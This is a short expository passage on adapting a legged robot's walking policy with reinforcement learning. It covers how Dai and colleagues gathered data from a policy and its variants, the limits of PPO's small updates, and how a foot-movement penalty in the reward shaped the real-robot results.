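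Dai and colleagues collected data from the finished policy, earlier versions of it, and versions with added noise. Data from the finished policy alone would have covered too few actions, and the model can make plausible but wrong predictions about actions it has rarely seen. Keeping the variants fairly close to the original policy made data collection safer and suited PPO's small updates, but it could also make it harder to find a very different gait.

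The adapted policies were reportedly competitive with conventional methods on the real robot. The reward penalised moving a foot that should be standing still, so this result doesn't show what a speed reward alone would teach. It does suggest that the source task's range of floors doesn't have to include the exact target floor if the robot can safely collect some data there.
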